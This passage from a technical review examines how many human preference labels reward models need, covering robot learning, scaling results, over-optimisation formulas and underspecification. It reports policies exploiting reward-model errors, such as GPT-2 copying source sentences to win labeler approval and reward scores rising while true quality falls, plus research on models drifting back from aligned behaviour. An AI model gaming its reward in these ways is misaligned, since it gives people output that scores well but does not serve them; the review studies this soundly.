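The expression inside L is the set of weights after one small training step on task i, where α is the step size. MAML looks for starting weights that predict preferences well after a little training on any one task, whereas ordinary pre-training would look for weights that predict them well on all ten tasks at once. When comparisons for a new task arrive, the method returns to these starting weights and adapts them again using all the comparisons collected so far.

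For each new task, the budget was one-twentieth of the largest number of comparisons used in earlier PEBBLE experiments, or between 200 and 2,500. A program again labelled the comparisons. With the pre-trained reward model, the robot succeeded almost every time on nearly all six tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful on the same budgets. With 20 times as many comparisons, PEBBLE did about as well as the new method.

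Performance stayed roughly the same with a twentieth of the preference labels, a saving that nobody appears to have measured for text. The researchers chose the factor of 20 in advance, so the true factor could be larger. On three of the tasks, halving the number of labels again made little difference.

Some of the saving also comes from how the method adapts. When Hejna and Sadigh kept updating the pre-trained weights instead of restarting from them each time, the model generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method. They also ran PEBBLE without its exploration stage, because they had found that exploration helped little with robot arms. The arm has to reach an object and then do something specific with it, which seldom happens through random exploration.

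Pre-training used 1.5 million comparisons, with 6,000 for each of the 25 variations of each of the ten tasks. That is 30 times as many as PEBBLE's largest budget for a single task. The comparisons took little effort to produce because the simulator could calculate every reward, but the experiment is still quite unlike pre-training on web text, which needs no labels.

Pre-training also made real human feedback practical. One expert user trained robots on four tasks with 36 to 100 comparisons per task, in sessions of about 20 minutes to an hour. On the arm tasks, the user skipped fewer comparisons and made fewer mistakes than with PEBBLE, probably because the pre-trained reward model led the arm towards objects, and people can easily tell a closed window from an open one.

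In a test with four users and 48 comparisons each, the method beat PEBBLE every time, but its performance declined when fewer than about 75% of a user's choices matched the true reward. Two users at that 75% level who made independent mistakes would agree with each other about 63% of the time, which is a typical agreement rate for people comparing summaries or chatbot answers.

The pre-trained reward model hurt performance on one human-labelled task, closing a door. It had learned from earlier tasks to reward grasping an object first, but the robot could close the door by slamming its arm into it. PEBBLE had no such bias and made good progress.

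*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses comparisons to work out which of many related tasks a person has in mind. The method picks the most informative comparison it can at each step, while allowing for mistakes in the person's answers. If an agent had already practised 1,000 equally likely tasks, a few dozen noisy comparisons could identify the right one, just as they could identify one useful feature of GPT-2.

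### Judging robots with vision-language models

A model trained on pictures and text from the web can also judge a robot's work, even if its training included little robot data. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), Yufei Wang and colleagues gave such a model a written description of a goal and pairs of images of a simulated robot, and asked which image in each pair was closer to the goal. They then trained a reward model on the answers. This procedure uses no human preference labels, but a person still has to write the description, and someone should check a sample of the answers before trusting them on a new task.

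Unlike the methods above, which get more information from each human comparison, this one replaces the human judge with a vision-language model. Any systematic mistake that model makes therefore becomes part of the reward.

### An agent that already plays the game

The agent that Jelley and colleagues trained to play *Bleeding Edge* is more like a language model, because it learned to imitate human play and then trained on 300 good examples before any preference training. They then used reward models built on the agent to train it to always choose the same launch pad.

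Every reward model was good enough for the left-hand pad, including those trained on only 100 comparisons, but more accurate ones generally worked better. The agent reached the right-hand pad only about 40% of the time after a day's worth of play, even though that pad looked just as easy.

Jelley and colleagues traced the difference to the starting agent. Each attempt begins at one of four places, two of them on the right-hand side of the island. The agent reached the left pad about equally often from all four, but only 1% of its successful trips to the right pad began on the right-hand side. In the half of attempts that began there, it almost never did what the reward model scored highly, so training had almost nothing to reinforce.

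Training on the 300 good examples seems to have partly caused the uneven progress towards the two pads, because it had made the agent's behaviour more reliable but less varied. When the researchers skipped that stage and started from the imitation-trained agent, progress was more even, although the final success rate was lower.

They solved the problem without collecting more labels. The reward model scored the recorded attempts, and the agent trained to imitate the best 20% of them before reinforcement learning began. The agent therefore went to the right pad more often at the start, and then learned to choose it consistently within the same amount of play.

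The coverage argument predicts this result. The two tasks used the same method and the same kind of labels, but the starting agent showed one behaviour far less often than the other. The experiment covers a single task in one game, so another difference between the two sides of the island might have contributed. But the remedy worked by making the behaviour more common, which is good evidence that its rarity was the main problem.

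Jelley and colleagues trained only the agent's last layer during this stage, to preserve what it had learned from human play. They found they didn't need a KL penalty, probably because training one layer already limited how far the agent could change.

### When pre-training on photographs barely helped

The best-known evidence against the value of pre-training comes from computer vision. For years, researchers started almost every vision network from one trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. He, Girshick and Dollár (*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, 2018) tested this practice on networks that find and outline objects in pictures. Pre-training sped up learning, but networks that started with random weights caught up if they trained for longer, even with a tenth of the data, or about 10,000 pictures. With only 1,000 pictures, they did much worse than the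 pre-trained ones.

Raghu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found something similar for medical images in *Transfusion*. On retinal photographs and chest X-rays, ImageNet pre-training made little difference to final accuracy, and small networks trained from scratch did about as well as large standard ones. With only about 5,000 retinal photographs for training, pre-training raised a large network's score by a couple of points but hardly changed the scores of smaller networks.

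These results fit the pattern that Hernandez and colleagues later found for code, where pre-training helped less when the fine-tuning data were plentiful or unlike the pre-training data. Retinal images look very different from the photos of dogs and cars used in pre-training.

The results from the object-finding experiments apply to some preference datasets more than others. People had outlined and named several objects in each picture, which supplies far more information than a choice between two pictures, so 10,000 of those pictures are worth many more than 10,000 preferences. A developer with a few thousand comparisons is probably closer to the case where training from scratch failed, while one with 800,000 might be in the case where it worked.

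Newer base models are pre-trained on broader data. CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many pictures as an ImageNet network, with captions that describe styles, actions and how objects relate to each other, while ImageNet gives only one object name per picture. A scorer built on such a model can therefore partly judge whether a picture fits its prompt before it is trained on any preference labels. The difference between CLIP and BLIP in the ImageReward results suggests that further improvements in pre-training can still replace many labels.

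For subjects that are rare on the web, the old results are still a reasonable warning, much as Bodo was for text. Hejna and Sadigh expect a similar limit in robotics, where a reward model trained from scratch would do better than an adapted one if the new task were different enough from the pre-training tasks.

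## Do larger or longer-trained base models need fewer labels?

Larger base models usually get a better result from the same labels. On one task, doubling the size of a reward model raised its accuracy about as much as tripling the labels would have. There is much less evidence that longer pre-training reduces the number of preference labels needed. In related experiments, doubling the amount of pre-training helped as much as using 1.03 to 4 times as much fine-tuning data, and in some conditions pre-training made models worse.

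### Doubling the labels or doubling the model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared the effects of adding labels and enlarging the model. They collected about 65,000 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of those choices. Doubling the number of labels raised accuracy on held-out choices by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

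Doubling the reward model's size raised accuracy by 1.8 points, and doubling the number of labels raised it by 1.1, so doubling the model's size helped as much as doubling the labels about 1.6 times (1.8/1.1). Since 2^1.6 is about 3, a reward model twice as large should need about a third as many labels for the same accuracy. By the same calculation, a model ten times larger would need less than a fortieth as many, but this is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied the number of labels only eightfold.

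The same team also tested the reward models on news articles, which the models had not been trained to judge, and found a similar gain per doubling of model size. The 1.3-billion-parameter model matched people's judgments 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%, a gain of about 1.7 points per doubling.

Part of the larger model's improvement was in detecting when a summary described the wrong person doing something. Given a summary and a copy with the people's roles swapped, the smaller model failed to prefer the original 7.1% of the time and the larger one 2.8%. But the larger model was still biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

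These slopes combine two effects of model size. A larger network can fit more complicated functions, and it can also learn more in pre-training. Hernandez and colleagues separated these effects for code, where a tenfold larger model benefited only 2.4 times as much from pre-training, but nobody separated them for summaries. The reward models had already been trained on more than 100,000 summaries written by Reddit users, so they weren't plain base models.

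Larger policies also produced better summaries. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to ones Reddit users had written. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figure was about 70%. Each policy was trained against a reward model of its own size, so the gain of about nine points reflects both a better reward model and a better model writing the summaries.

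### A minimum that size didn't lower

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that a reward model's size made surprisingly little difference when there were very few labels. Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs the researchers wanted, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels.

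With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number they all improved. The larger ones generally improved faster but didn't need substantially fewer labels to start improving. Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their setup.

The models trained on small datasets were limited by the number of labels rather than the number of training steps. Four passes through the same labels did no better than one, while a single pass through four times as many labels did much better.

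The figure of 2,000 doesn't apply to every task. Ziegler and colleagues got good results on sentiment with 2,500 four-way choices, and Galatolo and Beloucif's probes learned something from 500 pairs. The gold model scored answers to a broad mix of instructions, and its standard is probably harder to learn than positive sentiment.

The number of labels also affects how far a policy can safely train. As a policy trains against an imperfect reward model, its gold reward rises and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward R with

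R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the reward is βd.

If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats. If β falls to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79, at about 20 nats. In the experiments, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, so a larger reward model helped by lowering β, which let the policy train further before its true quality began to fall. More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the constants changed less smoothly with the number of labels than with reward model size.

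*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. This suggests a larger base model makes better use of each label, because it is less likely to rely on the most obvious difference between two answers.

### How much each further label adds

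Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean law for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats preference training as picking the best from a pile of answers whose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the largest KL divergence the policy may have, and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

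average gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Each comparison covers two answers, so M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of answers suit the prompt, about 2pM of these do. The best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is at most about σ√(2 log n) above the average. Increasing the number of suitable answers from 100 to 10,000 doubles log n and raises this limit by only 41%.

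The min means the scarcer of the two resources sets the limit. A policy that has to stay very close to its starting point can't use a large set of labels, and a policy with only a few labels gains nothing from moving far from it. The paper therefore suggests letting K grow in proportion to log(pM).

To test the formula, they had a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They then trained reward models on these labels, starting from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each trained reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest gold reward this selection reached for each number of labels. The table shows how well four formulas, each with two free constants, fitted the results for the smallest model.

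| Gold reward grows with | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They don't distinguish √(log M) from log M for the smallest model, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger models when the labels had no noise. The pattern also held, though slightly less closely, when a third of the labels were flipped at random, with the chance of a flip depending on how close the two answers were.

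The two logarithmic formulas have similar practical implications. Under √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 produces as much gain as going from 10,000 to 300,000. This is consistent with the ImageReward and HelpSteer experiments, where gains came early and then slowed.

The exact numbers may not carry over to ordinary datasets, because Aouad and colleagues varied M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each. Their 600 comparisons covered two prompts, and their 10,000 covered about 34. A normal collection of 10,000 comparisons would cover thousands of prompts and probably teach a reward model more. Each model also made one pass through its labels in batches of 600, so it was updated once on the smallest dataset and 500 times on the largest. Some of the apparent benefit of more labels could therefore come from more training. Gao and colleagues controlled for training time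 and found no such effect, but their smallest runs probably weren't this short.

Aouad and colleagues trained models of three sizes to test whether the formula held for each, not whether larger models needed fewer labels. The theoretical limit doesn't include model size. A better base model could still affect the limit through p, which the researchers also describe as a rough measure of how well preferences generalise across prompts. Because p and M appear only as a product, doubling p would have the same effect as doubling the number of labels. But p is a simplified quantity in a theoretical model of the problem, and they didn't measure how it depends on pre-training.

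### More prompts are not more labels

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) is often cited for the claim that RLHF gains little from more data. Its experiments used GLM4 models with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters, trained on a mix of chat, mathematics and code. The small gains came from adding prompts for training the policy. The policy improved quickly at first, then only marginally with more prompts, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

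These prompts need no labels. The researchers found the opposite for the reward model's training data, which needs labels or known correct answers. More data made the reward model better at picking the best of several answers, and new prompts helped more than new answers to the same prompts. The researchers therefore recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model and a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.

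*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, in policy training, raising the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered performance, probably because good prompts were scarce and the larger shares included worse ones.

Larger policies gained less from a fixed reward model in Hou and colleagues' experiments. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and also found that the larger one, which started with better answers, improved less. But the gold reward for both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one didn't exploit the reward model's mistakes any faster.

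Hou and colleagues found small total gains. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model and four answers per prompt, training raised a 9-billion-parameter policy's average score on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3. With more samples, the reward model's ability to pick good answers improved much more than the trained policy did. In this setup, the reinforcement learning may have limited the gains more than the labels did.

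### Longer pre-training and the transfer gap

Aghajanyan and colleagues found that the longer they pre-trained RoBERTa, the fewer adjustable parameters it needed to learn a task. This suggests that a longer-trained model would also need fewer labels, but they didn't test that.

In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Matthew Barnett varied both the pre-training and the amount of fine-tuning data. He took 15 copies of Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, from different points in its pre-training, and fine-tuned them on small samples from five collections of data. After 750 runs, he fitted the prediction error L with

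L(p, f) = (A p^(−α) + G) f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of pre-training steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. The term A p^(−α) shrinks as pre-training continues, while the transfer gap G remains however long pre-training lasts. The factor f^(−β) multiplies both terms and shrinks as the fine-tuning data grow. E is error that no training can remove.

If G is large compared with A p^(−α), more pre-training barely changes the total, and only more fine-tuning data will help. The last Pythia checkpoint had trained for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. The table, calculated from the fitted constants, shows how many times more fine-tuning data would have been needed to match the effect of pre-training for twice as long, or indefinitely.

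| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Twice as much pre-training | Unlimited pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 4.1 | about 40 |
| Emails from Enron | 0.595 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| A statistics textbook | 1.305 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Biographies from a fictional world | 2.570 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| A cat's genome | 0.548 | 1.03 | 1.1 |

For the fictional biographies, A p^(−α) had already fallen to 0.05, while G was 2.57. According to the formula, 20% more biographies would help as much as unlimited pre-training, because web text contains no facts about invented people. More pre-training was still very valuable for mathematics papers. But the figure of 40 is uncertain, because the confidence interval for G on those papers is 0 to 0.17, and if G were 0 there would be no limit.

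The cat genome has a small transfer gap but gained almost nothing from more pre-training. Barnett suggests the gap is small because there is little in the sequence that any model could learn, which fits the genome's high value of E. A small gap therefore doesn't by itself show that pre-training will help.

If preferences behaved the same way, longer pre-training would save many labels on qualities that models can learn from ordinary text, but few on one company's private conventions or one person's tastes. But Barnett measured next-token prediction in models of one size. He speculates that larger models have smaller transfer gaps, but did not test this because the extra runs were too expensive.

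Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, did include size. They pre-trained image classifiers with 2.5 to 38 million parameters on between 5% and 100% of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then fine-tuned them on four smaller collections. Their formula for the error rate adds the three effects instead of multiplying them:

E = E∞ + D_p^(−α)/λ_p + M^(−β)/λ_m + D_f^(−γ)/λ_f

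D_p and D_f are the amounts of pre-training and fine-tuning data, M is the model's size, and the remaining symbols are fitted constants. In Barnett's formula, better pre-training shrinks the error that fine-tuning data have to remove, whereas in this one the error due to scarce fine-tuning data doesn't depend on pre-training. A larger or longer-trained model can therefore compensate for a shortage of labels by reducing other error, but it can't reduce the error that the shortage causes.

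On ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, α was 0.62 and γ was 0.38. Doubling the pre-training data therefore cut the pre-training term by 35%, while doubling the fine-tuning data cut the fine-tuning term by 23%. Yang and colleagues conclude that pre-training data matter most, followed by model size and then fine-tuning data.

The exponents don't establish that order, because the effect on the error also depends on the λ constants. ImageNet100 is a subset of the photographs used for pre-training, so the models had already seen its pictures with their labels. The fit also looks unstable in places. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, α was 10.1, which would mean that doubling the pre-training data cuts the pre-training term more than a thousandfold. The researchers attribute this to CIFAR-10's simplicity, but a poor fit seems at least as likely.

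### When pre-training gets in the way

Pre-training can also make a model perform worse than one trained from random weights. Hernandez and colleagues saw this in their smallest models, with about a million parameters, when trained on more than 100 million characters of Python. The pre-trained models stayed worse than the ones trained from scratch even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model that size could use well. The researchers called this ossification, as if the weights had hardened and could no longer absorb new information.

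"Scaling Laws for Transfer" compares ossification to starting from an unusually bad set of random weights. It says that better training settings might have fixed the problem, since the ones used were tuned for training from scratch, and that large models might behave differently. Ossification is unlikely to affect preference training, where data are scarce. Ziegler and colleagues' 5,000 sentiment questions contained perhaps 3 million characters, far fewer than it took to ossify even the tiny models in the transfer study.

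*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes how longer pre-training can make a model more fragile, so that fine-tuning does more damage to what it already knew. Past some point, the damage outweighs the benefit of a better base model, which the paper calls catastrophic overtraining. This could matter for small datasets too. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the effect is worst when the fine-tuning task is very different from pre-training, and in that case keeping the model close to its starting point may not prevent it.

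Barnett's results show no such decline. On all four datasets, later checkpoints of Pythia did better after fine-tuning. But Pythia was trained on only about 107 tokens per parameter, and developers have since trained many small models on far more tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* predicts that this practice will make the problem worse.

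How much this matters for preference labels depends on how much training on them changes the model. Teaching the pre-trained model to favor some of the answers it already gives is a small change, so it should be relatively safe. Teaching it an unfamiliar task would be riskier. An over-trained model might learn what people prefer from just as few labels but lose some of its other abilities.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) studies how further training affects a model after preference training has worked. It measures what the model retains by how well the model compresses text. Further training worsens compression of small datasets faster than compression of large ones. Because there is far more pre-training data than data used to change the model's behaviour, the model tends to lose the recent behaviour first and drift back towards its earlier behaviour. The paper calls this elasticity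 and reports that it grew stronger with model size and the amount of pre-training data.

If so, a larger base model could need fewer labels to acquire a behaviour but more to keep it through later fine-tuning. The evidence for this is incomplete. The theory relies on an assumption about the data's distribution that still needs testing, and the researchers say cost prevented them from checking the effect systematically throughout pre-training and alignment. They also haven't determined how much data it takes for elasticity to appear. A developer who does no further training after preference fine-tuning may never encounter elasticity.

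### Spending on size or on labels

A developer with a fixed budget often gains more from a larger reward model than from more labels. Doubling Stiennon and colleagues' 64,000 comparisons would cost another $6,400 to $45,000 at the 10 to 70 cents a label estimated for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and judging summaries carefully took longer than that estimate assumes. Doubling the size of the reward model improved accuracy more than doubling the labels did, and the only added expense was computing. The developer can also discard the reward model after training, so its size doesn't make the final model more expensive to run. However, Hou and colleagues found that a larger reward model improved the trained policy less than its skill at choosing between answers would suggest.

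Whether a larger policy needs fewer labels depends on the target. It starts with better answers, so it should need fewer labels to reach a fixed standard. But it may need more to improve by a fixed amount, as with the stronger models in the VaPR experiments, which gained little from their first 3,000 pairs. Size alone was a poor substitute for labels on Reddit summaries. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on people's preferences beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a policy ten times larger trained only on example summaries.

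## Do few labels teach the behaviour that was intended?

A few thousand labels are usually enough to train a model to produce outputs the labellers like, on inputs similar to the ones they saw. But many different reward functions would achieve that, and which one the model learns depends largely on the base model's existing tendencies. The pre-trained knowledge that reduces the number of labels needed can therefore also cause mistakes that the labels don't reveal or correct.

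### Many rewards fit the same labels

Ziegler and colleagues tuned GPT-2 for cheerfulness and published three random continuations it wrote for one story excerpt. In all three, a police officer smiles at his visitors. A reward for cheerful writing could produce this, but so could a reward for smiling. The labels can be used to distinguish the two only if some of the continuations people compared were cheerful without smiles or gloomy with smiles.

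Suppose there were no such pairs, so the more cheerful continuation always had more smiling too. Let the difference between the two continuations be a in the model's cheerfulness feature and b in its smiling feature. With weights θ₁ and θ₂, the reward gap is

θ₁a + θ₂b

All weights that give the same total reward gap fit the labels equally well. If both weights start at zero, plain gradient descent moves each in proportion to the size of its feature. Smiling then supplies b² / (a² + b²) of the gap, where a is the size of the cheerfulness feature and b the size of the smiling feature. If pre-training has made the smiling feature three times as large as the cheerfulness feature, that share is 90%, and the reward model will score a gloomy continuation with a smile above a happy one without. The Adam optimiser evens out the step sizes, which lowers the share to about 75% but does not change the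 ranking. More labels of the same kind would not change it either.

Experiments have found a similar bias in real models. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on earlier work which found that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model could be predicted from how easy the feature was to extract after pre-training and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it.

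*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) compares RoBERTa models pre-trained on different amounts of text and fine-tuned on classification tasks where a grammatical rule and a superficial one both fitted every example. The model pre-trained on a million words strongly favoured superficial rules, and models tended towards grammatical ones only after more than a billion words. Yet models could represent both kinds of feature after relatively little pre-training. A base model can therefore represent the intended feature and still learn the wrong one from labels that fit both.

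### What 60,000 labels taught GPT-2 about summaries

The 2019 summarisation models are the clearest case of a model learning from labels to do something its designers didn't want. The table shows how often GPT-2 copied whole sentences from the source, before and after different kinds of training, and how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate.

| Training | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
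|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pre-training | 4% | 8% | 6 | 6 |
| 60,000 labels | 71% | 98% | 26 | 29 |
| Example summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 | 19 |
| Example summaries, then 60,000 labels | 6% | 30% | 11 | 20 |

Labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But they chose the first three sentences of the source over the model's summary 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

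The model copied selectively. It reused the first three words of 28% of Reddit posts, but almost never did so when a post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". Ziegler and colleagues could not attribute this selectivity to the labels, because GPT-2 also skipped greetings before fine-tuning.

Copying was partly a reasonable response to the instructions, which told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. Untuned GPT-2 was weak at paraphrasing. Its summaries were accurate only about 20% of the time, but they were accurate when it copied. This made copying and accuracy hard to tell apart, so a careful labeler would often have picked a copied summary.

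Labelers preferred copied text to human-written summaries, even though OpenAI considered the human-written ones accurate and better at capturing the overall message. OpenAI suspected that labelers were saving time by following a simple rule, "if the summary copies, then select it." To that extent, the reward model learned the preference expressed in the labels, and the problem was with the labels themselves.

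The agreement figures fit this explanation. On Reddit posts, the researchers and the labelers picked the same one of four summaries only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% among the researchers and 25% by guessing. If one summary is the best by the researchers' standard and wrong choices fall evenly on the other three, these rates imply that a researcher picks the best one about 76% of the time and a labeler about 56%. Carelessness could produce the lower figure, but random mistakes wouldn't favour copied text so consistently.

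The last row of the table shows how much the starting model mattered. Labelers followed the same instructions in both runs, but the model first trained on example summaries copied far less. It was also much less accurate, and labelers preferred the copying model's summaries at least 74% of the time. Each run collected labels on its own model's summaries, so the labels differed, but the starting model's behaviour clearly affected what it learned from 60,000 labels.

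### Changing only the pre-training run

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *Helping or Herding?* by keeping the labels fixed. They pre-trained five copies of T5, a Google text model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then trained five reward models from each copy, giving 25 for each task and size.

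The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. At the largest size, they predicted an average of 71.4% of people's choices between Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But two reward models from different pre-training runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, both for summaries and for chatbot answers.

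Some of those disagreements must have been between answers of nearly equal quality. But the answers that one reward model scored highest got significantly lower scores from reward models with a different pre-training run than from those with the same run. Near-ties can't explain that gap, so each reward model's scores must have depended partly on chance differences between pre-training runs. Larger models showed the same gap, and agreement fell further once a policy had trained against one of the reward models.

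Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when models that do equally well on familiar data behave differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports a similar effect in BERT, whose reliance on stereotypes varied with the random seeds used for pre-training and fine-tuning.

Reward models can also differ when they share the same pre-trained model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on one frozen Gemma model with the same preference data. Each layer had 2,048 weights, yet the ten gave different rewards to the same answers, and the differences were not just a constant added to every score. With frozen features, the usual loss has a single best fit if the labels fully determine the weights. So either the labels did not fully determine them, or training stopped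 before reaching the best fit.

Averaging reward models can cancel some of these errors. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation test, summaries picked using the largest single reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by an even larger reward model. Averaging five reward models from the same pre-training run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%.

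But averaging can't remove an error that all the reward models share. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers in the comparison data. After training against the averaged reward, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the source. People had slightly preferred copying in this dataset, and training turned that into a strong tendency to copy. This was four years after the GPT-2 experiments and with different labels.

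### Values that survive preference training

The family of base model causes lasting differences between reward models, unlike the accidental differences caused by seeds. Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as what the greatest or worst thing ever is. For reward models built on Gemma, the ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five about relationships and none about individual achievement. For those built on Llama, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The difference is moderate, since both families scored words like "love" highly.

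To see whether labels could remove the gap, they trained new reward models from small instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, when each model had seen roughly 50,000 pairs. It remained through the rest of training, which included a full second pass over the data.

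With another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More pairs reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but it took about 100,000 to largely remove it. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

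A developer with 5,000 labels should therefore expect the fine-tuned model to keep most of the base model's tendencies on matters the labels barely cover. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because one-word answers are an artificial test and neither "Freedom" nor "Love" is wrong. The labels may also have contained little information about whether people preferred "Freedom" or "Love".

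Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found something similar in policies. They asked models what someone would tell a friend whose cake deserved, say, one star out of five, and used a model of human politeness to infer how heavily informativeness and kindness weighed in the answers. They trained Qwen and Llama on two preference datasets with both DPO and PPO, making eight combinations.

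The weights moved most in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset then shifted them as expected, with Anthropic's HH-RLHF producing more kindness than UltraFeedback. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did under both datasets and both methods. The exception was the balance of honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project, which PPO brought to about the same value in every case. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so some of the lasting difference may come from earlier human feedback rather than pre-training.

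### Inputs unlike the labels

Reward models often do well on subjects their labels never covered. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA reward models on 69 changes of subject, difficulty or style. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge answers to Python programming tasks picked the better answer to 84% of US history questions. After training on easy visual-pattern puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones.

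The researchers think these results are misleading. Their reward models tended to prefer whichever answer was more predictable as ordinary text, and in most of the tests that was also the better answer. So they wrote questions where following the instruction meant giving the answer a person would be less likely to write. In a simplified example, the user asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The reward models often failed on questions like this, favouring what a person tempted by the money might write.

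Techniques that work directly with the models' internal representations did better overall than ordinary fine-tuning, but on 6 of the 15 hardest tests they still scored near or below chance. A score below chance suggests the model has learned another rule that usually agrees with the intended one.

Other changes reduce accuracy less. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), a reward model was right 72.3% of the time on familiar prompts and answers. Its accuracy was 70.3% after the prompts were translated into other languages, according to a survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). The survey also reports that the rewards implied by DPO-trained models lose up to 7% accuracy on answers from a different model, a larger drop than for ordinary reward models.

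More labels don't necessarily help much with unfamiliar requests. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can recognise which answer suits a prompt that asks for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. The first Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1, trained on about 80,000 preference pairs, scored 64.7%. Its successor, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 68.0%.

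That successor came last in another test. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models on the answers they disagreed about most, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging which model was right. The newer Skywork model agreed with Claude in 24.9% of its disagreements with other models, the older one in 44.1%, and the top-ranked model, built on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, in 91.6%. The ranking was very different from the one on RewardBench 2, a standard test.

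These percentages don't measure accuracy. When two reward models disagree, usually only one can win, so the average score is about 50% however good the models are. The judge was also a language model with its own tendencies. The experiment shows that standard tests miss large differences between reward models, but it doesn't show which models people would agree with.

### Narrow training with broad effects

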